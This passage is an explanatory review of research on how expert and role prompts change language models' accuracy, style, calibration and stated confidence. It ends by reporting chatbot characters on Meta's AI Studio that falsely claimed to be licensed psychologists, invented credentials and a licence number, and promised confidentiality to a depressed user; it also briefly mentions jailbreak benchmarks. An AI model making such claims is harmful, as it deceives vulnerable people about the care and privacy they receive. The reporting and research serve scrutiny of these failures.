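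Some early results showed large gains from role prompts. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2024) reports that they raised ChatGPT's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, from 53.5 to 63.8 per cent, and on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words from 23.8 to 84.2 per cent. The letter puzzle takes no expertise, and the paper attributes the gains to role prompts triggering step-by-step reasoning. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, note that one of the earlier paper's roles, for a coin-flipping task, was a coin. Current reasoning models write out their steps without a role prompt, so they may gain much less from one.

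### No reliable gain from 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested factual knowledge more directly in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. In the 2024 version of the study, they gave nine open models 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations; the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "boss". None of the roles made the models significantly more accurate than using no role, and a few made them less accurate.

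Roles from the same field as the question beat roles from other fields by only about 0.4 percentage points, or ten questions in 2,410. The researchers had expected a larger difference. Jiaxin Pei told The Markup (2024) that they had thought "engineers" would answer engineering questions better. "You are talking to a lawyer" also did slightly better than "You are a lawyer", which is hard to explain if the role works by making the model more expert.

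When Zheng and colleagues then picked the role that had produced the best result for each question, accuracy rose significantly. But this relies on hindsight, and even random guesses would almost always include the right option after 162 attempts. A useful method would have to choose the role before seeing the answer. The researchers trained classifiers to do this, but most of their methods barely beat a random choice of role, and for Qwen they did worse.

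They conclude that the effect of a role may be largely random. However, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant", and found that the personas changed the models' behaviour more than the rewordings did, on both factual questions and questions about values. Roles evidently have an effect beyond that of rewording the prompt, but it doesn't reliably lead to the right answer.

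### Three tests for a persona

Most of this research measured the effects of personas without defining what effects they should have. Luz de Araujo and Röttger's team proposed three requirements. A model with an expert persona should perform at least as well as it does with no persona. Irrelevant details about the persona, such as a name, should make no difference. Relevant details, such as level of education, should change accuracy in the expected direction.

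Each requirement has its own measure. The expertise advantage is simply

advantage = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it

and it should not be negative for an expert in the right field. For robustness, the researchers calculate the same difference for every irrelevant persona and take the lowest, which should be zero. Fidelity compares the expected ranking of several personas with their actual ranking, using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is

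τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

For example, one would expect an expert in history to do worst on a question about Minoan Crete, an expert in ancient history to do better, and an expert in Minoan civilisation to do best. If the last two swap places, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Perfect fidelity gives 1, and a complete reversal gives −1.

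Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. It never did significantly worse with personas tailored to each question, and it improved on 37 per cent of tasks with moderately specialised ones. With narrow specialist personas, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22 per cent of tasks and better on half as many.

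The tailored personas may have helped by giving hints rather than by assigning expertise, since a language model wrote them after reading the question. One of the examples it learned from was "You are an expert in computing the area of a circle", which reveals the method. Another described an expert in using information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That is an instruction, and one of the tasks tested whether models could do this. Fixed personas such as "You are an expert in math", which gave fewer hints, had no significant effect on average.

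Irrelevant details in the persona sometimes lowered the models' accuracy, in some cases by almost 30 percentage points, when researchers told them they had one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. At least one colour significantly lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on 59 per cent of tasks. Taking the worst of several personas exaggerates the problem somewhat, since one will usually do badly by chance, but a separate analysis that averaged over the personas also found a significant drop. A small change in accuracy after "You are an expert in physics" is therefore weak evidence that the expertise mattered, since "Your favorite color is green" can also change accuracy.

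The largest Llama and Gemma models often did better with more educated personas, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern. Matching the persona's field to the task made no significant difference in most cases. Averaged over all models and tasks, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points for each extra level of education, 0.8 for each level of specialisation and 0.2 for each step closer to the right field. Even a clear pattern for education would not show that a role makes a model more competent, because the model could be giving worse answers as "an uneducated person" and its usual answers as a graduate.

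Larger models did better with tailored experts and responded more to the persona's field, but they were not significantly more robust and did not do significantly better with fixed experts. The researchers also tried two remedies, separately and together: telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, and having it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. These remedies made the smaller models worse overall, but made the two models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust without losing the expertise advantage.

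### Better style and lower test scores

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a much larger drop in accuracy. In their main comparison, a model without a persona got 71.6 per cent of MMLU questions right. A minimal persona such as "You are a mathematician" lowered this to 68.0 per cent, and a persona of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) lowered it to 66.3 per cent. They suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions rather than recalling facts, and that a longer persona does this more.

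They studied six models and give full results for five. The sixth, Mixtral, appears only in an initial comparison. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the model with its default settings and the second is for the model with the persona matched to each category:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Conversation score (out of 10) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 58.4% | 8.74 / 7.16 | 85.5% / 87.4% |
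| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% / 69.0% | 7.56 / 7.53 | 60.3% / 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% / 46.3% | 7.23 / 7.46 | 52.9% / 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% / 50.5% | 6.51 / 6.73 | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% / 34.4% | 6.78 / 6.73 | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Among the first three models, accuracy fell more and refusals rose more in those with more training in following system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). The bottom two learned reasoning from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In conversation tests, almost any persona improved their reasoning, coding and science answers, and the matching expert helped little or no more than a random persona. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text in the prompt, which seems to encourage longer reasoning.

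Some of the losses on MMLU look too large to be explained by lost knowledge. Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions described a helpful assistant rather than a social scientist. With the same persona, Llama got 68.0 per cent on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects.

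The scoring method may be responsible for the drop in the table. The researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model was most likely to write next as its answer, instead of having it write one out. If a persona makes a model more likely to begin with a full sentence, those probabilities may no longer measure its knowledge accurately. The method also gave the two reasoning models no chance to reason. Zheng and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B insensitive to all 162 of their roles on questions from the same test. The drop may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, though neither study gives any reason to expect a persona to improve accuracy.

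### What the personas improved

Hu and colleagues measured conversational ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers out of 10. Expert personas raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.60 in science and 0.40 in reasoning, and lowered it by 0.65 in coding. Each category has only ten requests, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

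The individual examples are easier to interpret. When asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report, the model wrote a couple of plain sentences and scored 7. With a professional writer's persona, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points for comment, and scored 9. The persona did improve the email, since a good email depends mostly on tone and structure. In science, Hu and colleagues say that the persona added no facts but brought the format closer to what the judge expected.

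A persona can't make up for a mistake in the same way. One problem was to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes, two ones, gives less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it counted nine such outcomes. The two longer versions of that persona describe the mathematician as double-checking every calculation, but the long personas did not raise the average score in mathematics, so describing a model as careful evidently doesn't replace having it check its work.

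The most consistent gains were in refusing harmful requests. A long "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. The short version, "You are a safety monitor", raised it by half as much. The long version tells the model to maintain firm boundaries against harmful content, which is partly an instruction to refuse, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at judging what is dangerous.

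### Using a persona only where it helps

Since personas seemed to help with some requests and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to apply them selectively. The model generates requests suited to each of twelve personas and answers every request with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders, because models often pick an answer for its position. The persona's answer counts as better only if the model picks it both times.

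The researchers use the winning answers to train a small add-on to the model that reproduces the persona's behaviour without the prompt. They also train a gate to decide when to turn the add-on on. It calculates

R(x) = σ(W · h(x))

where h(x) is the model's early internal representation of the request x, W is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If R(x) is at least 0.5, the add-on is active. Otherwise the original model answers.

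On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the conversation score from 7.56 to 7.76 and left MMLU accuracy at 71.7 per cent. The gate used the add-on for about 6 per cent of MMLU questions and about three quarters of the safety prompts, so PRISM protects accuracy mainly by leaving factual questions to the original model. Results were weaker on other models. PRISM did not increase the number of harmful requests that Llama refused, and for the two reasoning models, the gate sent over 97 per cent of questions to the original versions.

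PRISM also uses the model itself to judge which answer is better. If the model tends to pick answers that sound expert, the training will make it produce more of them, whether or not they are right.

### Deeper, longer and less clear

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured style separately from accuracy on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in six fields. GPT-4o mini answered every question with no role, with a general expert role such as "You are an expert economist", with a detailed role chosen by text similarity, and with a detailed role that another model picked from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

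| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role picked by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost the same because the roles raised apparent depth but lowered clarity. Accuracy did not improve. Answers with a detailed role were substantially longer and often contained more caveats, technical terms and structured recommendations. Safety scores also rose with the detailed roles but fell slightly with the general one. The study didn't measure stated confidence, and more cautious wording doesn't necessarily lower it.

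Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing, so part of the gain in depth shows only that the model followed those instructions.

The roles helped most when people wanted advice. One sample question came from someone whose chest pain had lasted three days and got worse on the stairs. A cautious answer with clear steps is useful here, even if the role adds no facts to it. On advisory questions, a role picked by a model raised the average score very slightly, from 4.376 to 4.403 on a five-point scale. On questions that asked for an explanation, it lowered the average from 4.435 to 4.319. Using a role worked best in medicine and psychology, while using no role worked best in finance, law, science and technology.

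### The same facts in different words

Another of the study's sample questions was "How does raising interest rates actually bring down inflation?" As an illustration, here are two invented answers, which don't come from the experiment. Without a role, a model might write:

"Higher rates make loans more expensive, so people and businesses borrow and spend less. With fewer customers, sellers find it harder to raise prices."

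Told that it is an expert economist, it might write:

"Monetary tightening raises the cost of credit and thereby dampens aggregate demand. As demand weakens, upward pressure on the price level subsides."

"Monetary tightening" here means raising interest rates, and "aggregate demand" is total spending in the economy. Both answers describe the same chain of events, and neither mentions that it can take many months. A reader who doesn't know the terms might still think the second answer came from someone who knew more. Mentioning the delay would add information, whichever words the answer used.

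A model acting as judge can make the same mistake. Xiao and colleagues warn that such judges may prefer long answers, structure and professional terminology even when they don't know which prompt produced an answer. No people rated the answers in their study, so it can't show whether human readers would be less impressed. But people often treat fluency and technical language as signs of competence, because a person usually has to study some economics to talk like an economist. A language model can learn the vocabulary without the competence, and a role prompt can get it to use that vocabulary. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may lead users to overestimate how reliable a model is, even though irrelevant details such as a favourite colour can change its accuracy.

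None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, which may respond to roles differently. But the evidence gives little reason to add "You are an expert" to a factual question. Someone who wants a particular tone can ask the question without a role, then ask the model to rewrite the answer for a patient or a client. A similar remedy worked in the largest models Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, and asking in two steps lets the person compare the rewrite with the original answer.

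## How an assigned role changes stated confidence

Xiao and colleagues found that detailed expert roles made answers longer and added caveats, but they didn't ask the model how sure it was. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did ask. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, they report that models state higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, while answering about equally well in both roles. If so, the role causes the overclaiming, though their prompts also allow a more innocent explanation.

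### Ten questions at a time

The study's design comes from Moore and Healy, who reviewed how people estimate their own test scores. People tend to guess too high after a hard test and too low after an easy one, and their guesses about other people are off by even more in the same direction. Someone who gets nine out of ten on an easy quiz might guess eight for themselves and seven for everyone else. If the others also got nine, this person wrongly believes they did better than average, an error psychologists call overplacement.

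In their main tests, Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in batches of ten. The high-school and college questions on physics, chemistry and biology came from MMLU. The hardest questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who have a PhD or are working towards one. All three models were released between February and May 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

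One prompt asked the model to answer ten questions. A separate prompt showed the same questions and told the model to "estimate how many questions you can answer correctly", from 0 to 10. If the model wrote 7, its stated confidence for the batch was 70 per cent. Forecasting a test score isn't quite the same as telling a user "I am 90 per cent sure" about one answer.

The researchers then repeated the test with three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. All three models gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the randomly chosen person, while Claude's were closer to its actual score. Accuracy stayed much the same throughout.

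### A prediction about someone else

The paper describes the model as adopting a persona and then estimating its own confidence. But in the appendix, only the prompts for answering questions assign the model a persona, using "You are a" followed by the role. The confidence prompt describes another person, A, who is an expert or a layman in the subject, and asks how many questions A can answer correctly. So when the model answered as an expert, it predicted a different expert's score rather than its own.

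A model can reasonably predict different scores for different people, because someone who guesses at random among four options averages 2.5 out of ten, and a physicist should do much better than that on physics questions.

Xu and colleagues score these predictions with the formula

overplacement = (confidence_others − accuracy_others) − (confidence_self − accuracy_self)

A positive score means that the model rated the other person too high compared with itself. This reverses the usual meaning in psychology, where people overplace themselves. In this invented example, the model gets six out of ten whatever its role:

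| Whose score | Predicted | Model's actual score | Gap | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| An expert's | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| A layman's | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so it cancels out and the expert's score is 0.9 − 0.7. The score shows only that the model expects an expert to do better than it would.

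The formula's "accuracy_others" is the model's own accuracy while playing the expert, which may differ from real experts' accuracy. If real experts would get nine out of ten right, the prediction of 0.9 was correct. Using their accuracy in the formula gives (0.9 − 0.9) − (0.7 − 0.6) = −0.1, so the score no longer shows overplacement of experts.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the claim that models predict experts will do better than laypeople. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that expert personas can easily manipulate models into inflated confidence. To test that, the researchers would have to tell the model that it is the expert and ask how many questions *it* can answer.

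### Roles described as "you"

In a second experiment, on race, gender and age, both prompts told the model "you are" a person of a certain description, and the confidence prompt asked how many questions "you" can answer. In every role, Llama and Claude predicted fewer correct answers than they got. They underestimated themselves more as women than as men, and more as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. Their accuracy hardly changed across roles. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for every group.

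This is better evidence that a role can change stated confidence without changing competence, although these roles led to underclaiming and were unrelated to expertise. The results on race are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction says models are more confident in an Asian role than in other racial roles, but its conclusion lists that role among those that make most models underconfident. Two further models, Gemma2-9B and Mixtral-8x7B, were more confident relative to their accuracy than the others, so the underconfidence may not be general.

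### Asking for confidence separately

Xu and colleagues also propose the separate confidence prompt to reduce overconfidence. They suspect that working out an answer interferes with judging how hard the question is, so the model gives a standard high number instead.

They compared it with several alternatives. The ordinary method asks for an answer and a confidence level together, one question at a time. A "quiz" prompt asks the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. These are the average calibration errors (ECE) in percentage points, recalculated from the nine combinations of subject and level that the paper reports for each model:

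| Model | Ordinary | Quiz | Separate prompt | Reduction from ordinary | Reduction from quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 | 46% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 | 58% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 43% | 26% |

The paper reports a 58.4 per cent reduction for GPT-4o, but it appears to have swapped the average errors of GPT-4o and Claude. The 58.4 per cent reduction is Claude's, and GPT-4o's is about 43 per cent. The comparison with the quiz prompt is fairer because both methods use batches of ten, and it shows an even smaller improvement for GPT-4o.

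The method makes estimates more accurate on hard questions but can make them less accurate on easy ones. On expert-level physics, the error in Claude's estimates fell from 55.6 to 16.7 points. On college biology, where Claude got almost 90 per cent right, the error rose from 4.2 to 17.1 points because Claude underestimated itself. Only GPT-4o's estimates matched the difficulty of the questions noticeably better. Claude and Llama gave fairly similar estimates whatever their accuracy, so much of their improvement may come from lowering their usual estimate.

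In a further test, GPT-4o answered 100 hard factual questions from SimpleQA. It was 87 per cent confident and 31 per cent accurate with the ordinary method, and 25 per cent confident and 36 per cent accurate with the separate prompt. The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for the second result, which can't be right, because the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points. The separate prompt still did far better than the ordinary method, whose error was 56 points.

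A user could copy the method by pasting a list of questions into one chat and asking how many the model would get right, and pasting the same list into another chat to get the answers. An estimate of four out of ten is a useful warning, but the user can't tell from it which six answers to distrust.

### Emergency doctors and routine patients

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) isolated the role more cleanly. They changed only one thing in the system prompts of five medical language models, adding the sentence "You are a" followed by the role. The roles included an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse and a helpful assistant, and they also tested the models without a role. Each model read a patient's details and chose whether the patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. In 1,466 cases, the patient had come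 to an emergency department with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke. Another 201 cases described more routine complaints.

The researchers calculated the ECE from the probability that the model assigned to each of the three possible answers. They did not ask the models how confident they were. A model can assign a probability of 0.95 to an answer and still generate a reply that expresses doubt, so these results concern the model's internal preference and not its stated confidence.

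On emergency cases, the medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and reduced the ECE by about as much. On routine cases, they lowered accuracy by about 10 points and worsened calibration. The abstract calls the losses comparable to the gains, but by these figures the accuracy loss was about half the gain. Across all cases, the effects largely cancelled out.

The medical roles also made the models recommend emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. This alone could explain both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the model has 80 per cent confidence in every answer, with or without the role, and that the role only makes it readier to choose emergency care:

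| | Emergency cases: accuracy / ECE | Routine cases: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 60% / 0.20 | 80% / 0 |
| Emergency physician | 80% / 0 | 70% / 0.10 |

The role improves calibration in one setting and worsens it in the other, although the model has gained no medical knowledge and its confidence stays the same. The paper reports accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but not average confidence, so it doesn't show whether the roles raised the models' stated confidence.

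The role's bias towards emergency care may still be useful in an emergency department, because missing a stroke is usually worse than sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. The researchers did not test a family doctor's role, which might have suited the routine cases better.

One test compared prompts that described a "cautious" or a "bold" emergency physician, to see whether the models became more careful. The effect depended on the model. In the cautious role, HuatuoGPT-72B recommended emergency care for 72 per cent of patients, compared with 69 per cent in the bold role. MedGemma-27B recommended it for 85 per cent in the cautious role and 87 per cent in the bold one. The cautious role also changed the mix of mistakes HuatuoGPT-72B made. As a plain emergency physician, it overrated the urgency of about one case for every 100 it underrated. As a cautious one, it overrated about 14 for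 every 100 it underrated, so it still mostly made the more dangerous error of underrating urgency.

The roles also sometimes made models less likely to write the answer to which they had assigned the highest probability. In routine cases, that likelihood fell by about 20 percentage points for some smaller models. A developer who monitored only the assigned probabilities could then be measuring confidence in an answer that the patient never sees.

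### Parts of the network that raise stated confidence

When a model states its confidence as a number, such as "90", researchers can look for the parts of the network that raised it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Wired for Overconfidence*, mainly with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The prompts assigned no roles.

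Before it writes a number, a model gives every possible next token a score. Zhao and colleagues measured whether these scores favoured high or low confidence:

L = average score of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average score of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

The researchers then replaced the model's wrong answers with correct ones, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. In many cases L fell sharply, though ideally it would have risen. They used these cases to trace what had been keeping L high.

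They found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers of the network. Of the ten that mattered most, eight were the same on all three sets of questions for Qwen, and seven for Llama. To test whether these components really cause the high numbers, the researchers weakened their effect just before the model wrote its confidence. If h is a component's output and v is the direction associated with overconfidence, they replaced h with

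h − αv

where α sets the strength. On one set of questions, the best setting reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. On MMLU the improvement was smaller, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. A larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results on two sets of questions.

A further test with the smaller Qwen model suggests what these components respond to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced that answer with the correct one, "politician", with a plausible but wrong one, "priest", and with an unrelated one, "board game". They made the same kinds of replacement for many other questions. L fell by an average of 8.50 with the correct answer, 7.71 with a plausible wrong one and 8.68 with an unrelated one.

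In these cases, confidence dropped by about the same amount whatever replaced the model's own answer. The components seem to raise confidence in what the model has said, true or not. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to name an error when it also appears outside their own reasoning. This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers had selected questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence. On other questions, the correct answer raised confidence, and a different set of components was responsible.

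An expert role might raise stated confidence through these same components. Researchers could test this by keeping the model's answer fixed, adding "You are an expert" to the prompt, and measuring whether the components raise stated confidence more than they do without the role.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

Stated confidence matters more if it also affects what a model does, which Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, first without and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 per cent of questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right.

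GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second round much better than the difficulty of the question did. The researchers measured this confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled using other questions with known answers.

They then altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident. At the low-confidence extreme it abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions, and at the high-confidence extreme on only 7.0 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions that it did answer fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. Per 100 questions, that works out as follows:

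| | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 66.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Highest confidence | 7.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 |

The more confident Gemma gave far more correct answers, but also three times as many wrong ones. Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The experiment doesn't completely separate confidence from reluctance to abstain. The researchers found the "high confidence" pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which its preference was slight, so it isn't surprising that adding this pattern reduced abstention. They also attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers. But the model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so this explanation nearly restates the result.

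The results on verbal confidence don't have this weakness, though they are only correlations. Each of four models was shown its own earlier answer and asked to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the models' internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they helped predict when the model would abstain. A model's stated confidence evidently reflects something that also guides its behaviour, even when it is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

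Telling the model how sure it must be before it answers works only roughly. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold T. From its choices they estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. If C is its confidence in per cent, this was approximately

T = 1.80C − 97.6

At 80 per cent confidence, T is about 46, so GPT-4o would usually abstain if told to answer when more than 60 per cent sure. The instruction influenced other models to different degrees.

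None of these tests involved roles. But if an expert role raised a model's confidence in this deeper sense, the model would not only change its wording but also answer questions it would otherwise have declined. It might also skip lookups like the ones Qwen skipped in Bronder's tables.

### Teaching a model its own record

Several researchers have tried to correct overconfidence through the prompt alone. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. It states its confidence c in each answer and receives a score. With four options, the scores are

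right: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

Raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent adds only 5 points to the reward for a right answer (from 55 to 60), but adds 100 points to the penalty for a wrong one (from 87 to 187).

Under this rule, the model's expected score is highest when it states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70 per cent and the model says so, its expected score is about 19 points. The expected score falls to about 13 if it claims 90 per cent, and to minus 14 if it claims 99 per cent. Fang and colleagues use the game to prompt the model, not to train it. Before each new question, they paste the record of all 50 rounds into the prompt, with notes on whether the model has been overconfident, and then tell it to think step by step.

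Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, the results were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence levels would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

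Fang and colleagues report that their method reduces the ECE by 58 per cent, but step-by-step reasoning achieves about four fifths of that reduction without the game. The method works largely by making the models more accurate, which brings their accuracy closer to their stated confidence. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B began with an accuracy of 12.8 per cent and an ECE of 0.833, so its average confidence can't have been much above 96 per cent and was probably close to it. With the full method, its accuracy rose to 82.2 per cent and its ECE fell to 0.106. For the reasoning model o3-mini, the ECE fell only slightly, from 0.101 to 0.087.

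The game record may be most useful for a model that already reasons as well as it can but overstates its results. The reduction from 0.166 to 0.130 is a fairer estimate of what the record adds, though AUROC also fell slightly. The model's average stated confidence was closer to its average accuracy, but its confidence was no better at identifying wrong answers.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

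Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tried more than eight ways of measuring the confidence of models that answer questions about medical images. All eight models they tested, from three families and with 2 to 38 billion parameters, were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65.1 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was 95.4 per cent. The researchers measured this confidence by asking each question 20 times and seeing how often the answers agreed, so overconfidence isn't limited to what models say about themselves. Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably better calibrated.

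No prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. Step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. Asking for several possible answers with a probability for each was a partial exception, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.356 on open-ended questions.

Simple arithmetic worked much better. In a method called Platt scaling, the researchers take questions with known answers and fit a curve that converts the model's confidence c into a more realistic figure:

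corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + b))

The data determine a and b. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the average expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on other questions.

The correction doesn't make it easier to choose which answers to check, because it changes the confidence scores but keeps them in the same order. A wrong answer with a high score still ranks above a right one with a low score, and the AUROC stays the same. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking somewhat by adding a separate signal of whether the answer depended on the image, which raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

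Platt scaling also needs questions with known answers, similar to those the model will face. If a developer fits the curve without a role and later adds "You are an expert radiologist" to the prompt, the correction may no longer be right. The developer would have to measure confidence and accuracy again with the role in place.

### How doctors responded to the roles

Byun and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees 90 per cent confidence beside a wrong diagnosis may skip a laboratory test or delay the right treatment. For example, a clinician might order a second test only when the model's stated confidence is below 85 per cent. If the model is right 65 times in 100 but always states 95 per cent confidence, the clinician would order no second test for any of the 35 wrong answers. Real clinicians may give the number less weight than in this hypothetical case. Xu and colleagues leave the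 effect of confidence on people's trust and decisions to future research.

Abdullahi and colleagues showed three clinicians answers written in different roles, but didn't vary the stated confidence. Two had more than ten years' experience, and the third had recently graduated. All three co-wrote the paper, but they didn't know which answer came from which role. Each compared 50 pairs of answers to patients' questions for safety and 50 pairs of explanations of triage decisions for the quality of the reasoning. In every pair, one text came from a medical role and the other from the helpful assistant role or the model without a role.

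When the clinicians were at least 50 per cent confident in their judgement, they preferred the medical role's answer on safety 77.5 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as support for using language models as judges, since the model judges had also tended to prefer the medical roles. But the researchers had chosen the pairs so that three model judges unanimously preferred the medical role's answer in half of them and the other answer in the rest. Clinicians who agreed with the judges would therefore have chosen the medical role's answer only about half the time. If the clinicians' confident judgements were spread evenly over the two halves, they must have disagreed with the judges in at least 55 per cent of the pairs where the judges had preferred the other answer.

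The clinicians may have been right to do so, because the medical roles may have given safer advice. They agreed only moderately with one another (average Cohen's kappa 0.43, from just 16 responses). They reported low confidence on the quality of the reasoning in 95.9 per cent of their responses, and a patient would have even less basis for judging the same explanation.

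## Chatbots that present themselves as licensed clinicians

Abdullahi and colleagues found that giving a model the role of a doctor can make it better or worse at triage, but the role doesn't license it to practise. Chatbot characters on Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, two platforms where anyone can design a character, have claimed to hold licences, and some have given licence numbers.

### A licence number on Instagram

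The best-known exchange comes from 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, published in April 2025. The reporter told an AI Studio chatbot about being severely depressed and asked whether it was a licensed therapist. It falsely replied that it was a licensed psychologist and that everything they discussed was "completely confidential". When the reporter asked for its credentials, it made up a doctorate from an accredited programme, a board certification and over ten years of experience. It then gave a fake licence number, LP94372, and offered to explain how to verify it.

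The chatbot claimed much more than was in its persona description, which Meta's software had filled in automatically. Jackson (2025), in *Instagram's AI Chatbots Make Up Therapy Credentials When Offering Mental Health Advice*, quotes the description: "MindfulGuide has extensive experience in mindfulness and meditation techniques." Jackson doesn't say who created MindfulGuide or what they typed, and a creator can add further instructions in the settings. But the quoted description doesn't include a licence, doctorate or certification, so the model probably added them itself.

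Meta's software can also exaggerate a character's role before any conversation starts. When Jackson described a new character as "Therapist", the software named it "Mindful Maven". When she changed the description to "Expert therapist", the software named it "Dr. MindScape".

### Who supplied the credential

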